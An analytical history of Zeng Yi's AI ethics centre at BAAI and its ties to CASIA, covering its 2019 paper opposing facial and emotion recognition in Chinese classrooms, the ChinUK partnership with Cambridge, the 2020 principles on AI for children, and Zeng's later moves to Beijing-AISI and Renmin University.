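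The preamble to the national principles mentions sustainable development. DigiChina's translation describes it as economic, social and ecological and doesn't mention the UN, but the English version posted by the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) refers to the "UN sustainable development goals". Zeng helped to produce the official English text, so the addition may have been his, or the committee may have wanted a phrase that foreign readers would recognise. Either way, a text Zeng had worked on referred to the UN's goals by June 2019, about a year before the earliest datable use of "Sustainable Development" in the centre's name.

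## The centre's staff, its ties to CASIA and its first work

The earliest known paper to name the centre is *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond*, from September 2019. Zeng wrote it with Enmeng Lu, Yinqian Sun and Ruochen Tian. All four listed CASIA as an affiliation, but only Zeng also listed the BAAI centre.

This suggests that a group at CASIA did the work and that BAAI was named because of Zeng's new post. It does not show how many people worked at the centre. Researchers often list only their main employer, so Lu or the others could have worked there part-time without listing it. The centre may also have had managers and organisers who did not write papers.

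### The case against cameras in classrooms

The paper reviews news reports, regulations and earlier studies, and contains no experiments. Zeng and colleagues accepted many uses of facial recognition, such as finding missing children and diagnosing genetic disorders, but also described its failures. In one police trial in South Wales, 2,297 of 2,470 matches were wrong. A leak at SenseNets, a company in Shenzhen, exposed more than 2.5 million personal records, and people cannot replace a face as they can a password. Identifying people by other physical traits carries similar risks. In one study they cited, researchers could tell East Asians from South Americans by their walk about 80% of the time, so a rule that covered only faces would fail to address much of the problem.

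Their main case study was Chinese classrooms. China Pharmaceutical University had reportedly introduced facial recognition to track attendance and monitor behaviour. At about the same time, a photograph spread online showing a Megvii demonstration product that counted how often pupils raised their hands or leaned over the table. The education ministry soon said it would curb such uses.

Zeng and colleagues doubted that software could read emotions, because emotions are complex and the software only measures points on a face and the relations between them. They also thought it would harm teaching. Teachers would come to rely on statistics about their pupils, which Zeng and colleagues compared to mirror images, instead of getting to know them by talking to them. Pupils might fake expressions for the camera and come to hate the technology. They noted that schools could use the same cameras to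 watch teachers, and applied Confucius's rule against doing to others what you would not want done to you. They concluded that facial and emotion recognition in classrooms "should not be supported".

The argument about teaching is the strongest of these, since it would hold even if the software became accurate. The doubt about reading emotions is plausible, but they cited no study for it. They were also not quite consistent, because they had earlier listed attendance tracking among the benefits of facial recognition in education. They also described the Swedish data protection authority's decision to fine a school for using facial recognition to track attendance in a trial with 22 students.

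Zeng deserves credit for signing this as a BAAI director. Megvii was one of BAAI's partners, and the paper also reported a study in which software from Megvii, IBM and Microsoft misjudged gender most often for darker-skinned women. Zeng and his colleagues were more careful about the police. They warned that badly run surveillance could infringe on freedom, but the police errors they described were made by British forces, and they listed catching jaywalkers among the technology's uses in transport.

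### Six technical recommendations

The paper ends with six things for engineers to do:

1. Make recognition more accurate and robust outside the laboratory, and leave final decisions to a person.
2. Protect stored data better, with access controls and audits.
3. Reduce the differences in accuracy between genders and ethnic groups.
4. Build working systems for consent, for withdrawing data and for retraining models afterwards.
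5. Develop models that learn from encrypted data and disclose as little as possible about individuals.
6. Consider ethics throughout a system's life, and involve organisations that evaluate risks.

The fourth is the most interesting technically. A photograph is easy to delete from a database but hard to remove from a model trained on it, because training adjusts the model's parameters in response to a great many photographs, and no single parameter holds the person's face. The sure way to remove the photograph's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which is too expensive to do for every request. Zeng and colleagues called this the "real technological bottleneck" and asked for ways to retrain at minimum cost, but did not propose one.

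They cited the Beijing AI Principles because the principle on informed consent calls for ways to revoke data. The recommendation turns that principle into an engineering problem, which partly answers TechNode's complaint that the principles had no concrete steps. There is no sign that the group later built such a system at BAAI.

### Who worked with Zeng

There is no known staff list or job notice for the BAAI centre. Two people besides Zeng have listed it as their workplace in online profiles, one as its manager and the other as a student or intern, so it was more than a title for Zeng, at least for a time. Both used the centre's later name, which includes "Sustainable Development", so they were probably there in 2020 or later.

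Zeng's colleagues at CASIA are much easier to identify. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which CASIA hosts, lists seven research fellows, all with CASIA posts. Lu is a research engineer there and Kang Sun an assistant professor. That centre's list of principles and papers shows who wrote most of the group's work.

| Person | Work from 2019 and 2020 | CASIA post | BAAI post |
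|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | All of the work below | Professor | Director of the centre |
| Enmeng Lu | Beijing AI Principles; facial recognition paper; report on facial recognition and public health; principles on AI for children | Research engineer | None known |
| Kang Sun | Report on facial recognition and public health; principles on AI for children | Assistant professor | None known |
| Yinqian Sun | Facial recognition paper | Affiliation only | None known |
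| Ruochen Tian | Facial recognition paper | Affiliation only | None known |

Lu, who is credited with "participation" in the Beijing AI Principles, is the only person besides Zeng known to have worked on the text. In the introduction to an interview for National Science Review, Jia (2020) wrote that Zeng had "jointly led" the drafting but did not say with whom, so someone more senior than Lu may also have been involved.

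The list covers work that the centre's scientists did at any institution. It includes the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018 and UNESCO's recommendation, which was not CASIA's own work. The facial recognition paper could therefore be BAAI's work even though it appears on the list.

Later publications repeat the pattern of the 2019 paper. The CASIA centre's translation series describes *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, a 2020 journal article, as the work of scholars from Cambridge, BAAI, ChinUK, CASIA and Peking University. Zeng is the only one of the article's five authors with a known tie to BAAI.

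### ChinUK and the division of Zeng's roles

ChinUK, launched on 4 November 2019, belonged to CASIA on the Chinese side. CASIA's vice-president, Cheng-Lin Liu, exchanged the memorandum with Price. The International Research Center's account of the launch describes Zeng as a professor at CASIA, and Zeng spoke of a "CASIA-LCFI partnership" (LCFI is the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge). GESDA also places ChinUK at CASIA and lists Zeng's BAAI post separately.

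BAAI's deputy director, Gang Cao, attended the ceremony as a guest, as did an official from the British embassy and a deputy director of a research centre at the science ministry. BAAI's conference had opened four days earlier, and Danit Gal, who spoke there on ethics, also gave a talk at ChinUK's first workshop. The two institutions seem to have been on good terms.

There is no record of why CASIA signed and BAAI did not. The simplest explanation is that CASIA employed Zeng and his group, so it could commit their time to a partnership. All six of ChinUK's research fellows had CASIA posts and are on the staff list of CASIA's international centre.

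In practice, the work of the BAAI centre and ChinUK overlapped. In 2020 they began a series of surveys on AI and a "healthy society", starting with the one on facial recognition during the epidemic. Zeng directed the BAAI centre and co-directed ChinUK, and he wrote the report with Lu, Kang Sun and Samuel Curtis. Lu and Sun were ChinUK fellows, at least later. One small group seems to have used whichever name suited the project: BAAI's for a set of principles from Beijing, CASIA's for an agreement with a foreign university, and both for a public survey.

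### The principles on AI for children

In 2020 the group wrote a second set of Beijing principles. BAAI often gets the credit for publishing them, which is plausible, but the text names no issuing body. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Artificial Intelligence for Children* lists fifteen endorsers at the end, with BAAI first and CASIA second. Zeng, Kang Sun and Lu wrote it. It is safest to say that Zeng's group wrote the principles and BAAI was their leading institutional supporter.

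The principles draw partly on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and are stricter in several places than the Beijing AI Principles of 2019. Products for children should meet higher standards of robustness and controllability, because researchers do not yet know how AI affects children and children behave unpredictably. Developers should fit their explanations to a child's age and make it clear when a child is dealing with a machine. Children and their guardians should be able to refuse data collection and have collected data erased. The principles also include a demand that governments "severely punish" those who use AI to violate children's rights, which has no counterpart in the Beijing AI Principles.

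Companies including Xiaomi, Megvii and the tutoring company TAL signed this text under their own names, which companies had not done in 2019. The principles do not mention facial or emotion recognition, although Zeng and Lu had also written the 2019 paper against its use in classrooms. A school could argue that classroom cameras are compatible with collecting data in a "legal, proper and necessary" way, and signing did not require Megvii to give up anything specific. Zeng and Lu may have left the subject out to win broad support, or they may have thought that general principles should not name particular products.

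### Where the work is now

CASIA's international centre had begun the translation series by 2021. Its three research tasks were to compare ethical principles from around the world, build platforms that help developers avoid risks, and build AI models that behave ethically. The first task continues the 2018 survey by Zeng, Lu and Cunqing Huangfu. ChinUK became one of the centre's international projects, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh succeeded Price as co-director in 2021.

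Zeng is the founding dean of the larger Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Like BAAI, it is a "new-type research and development institution", but it answers to the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. According to Beijing Normal University, whose researchers take part, the institute aims to connect safety research with corporate self-regulation and government oversight, and also studies long-term risks. It has invited research teams from institutions including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua, but the named partners do not include BAAI.

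Zeng also directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which studies how to keep very capable AI under control and in harmony with people. CASIA leads the laboratory, with support from Peking University and Beijing Normal University. The 2019 group moved into these bodies with Zeng. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), sets out their ideas on the subject. In that paper, Lu listed the laboratory, Beijing-AISI, CASIA and a body called Long-term AI as affiliations, while Kang Sun listed only Beijing-AISI and Long-term AI. None of the sixteen authors listed BAAI.

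Zeng has since taken a post at Renmin University of China. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* still described him as a researcher at CASIA, but by July the news site Guancha called him a chair professor at Renmin's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence. It is unclear whether he still holds a position at CASIA.

The partnership with Cambridge has outlasted these changes. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh lead the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. The programme's latest report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group included Zeng and Lu, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option to shut a system down. These recommendations are much more specific than the 2019 principle on controlling risks.

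### Whether the centre still exists

Zeng still listed his BAAI affiliation on his slides in November 2020, next to that of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The translation series, which began in 2021, also gave his title at the BAAI centre. In June 2022, *Analyst seeks bigger role for AI in development* (Zhang 2022) instead identified him as director of the centre at CASIA. A newspaper has room for only one or two titles, so this is weak evidence that he had stopped using the BAAI one.

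Fuller biographies are better evidence, and two of them don't mention BAAI. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists his posts at CASIA, Beijing-AISI and Long-term AI and his seats on about eight committees and networks. The other is a profile by UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, where he is a senior fellow. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists Bu Yuyan as a contributor from BAAI but Zeng under the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing-AISI, so he had probably left the directorship by then.

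BAAI is not known to have announced the centre's closure or a successor to Zeng, so it is unclear whether the centre closed. BAAI could have appointed another director or moved the work into a different department, and Bu's contribution shows that it still took part in discussions of AI safety.
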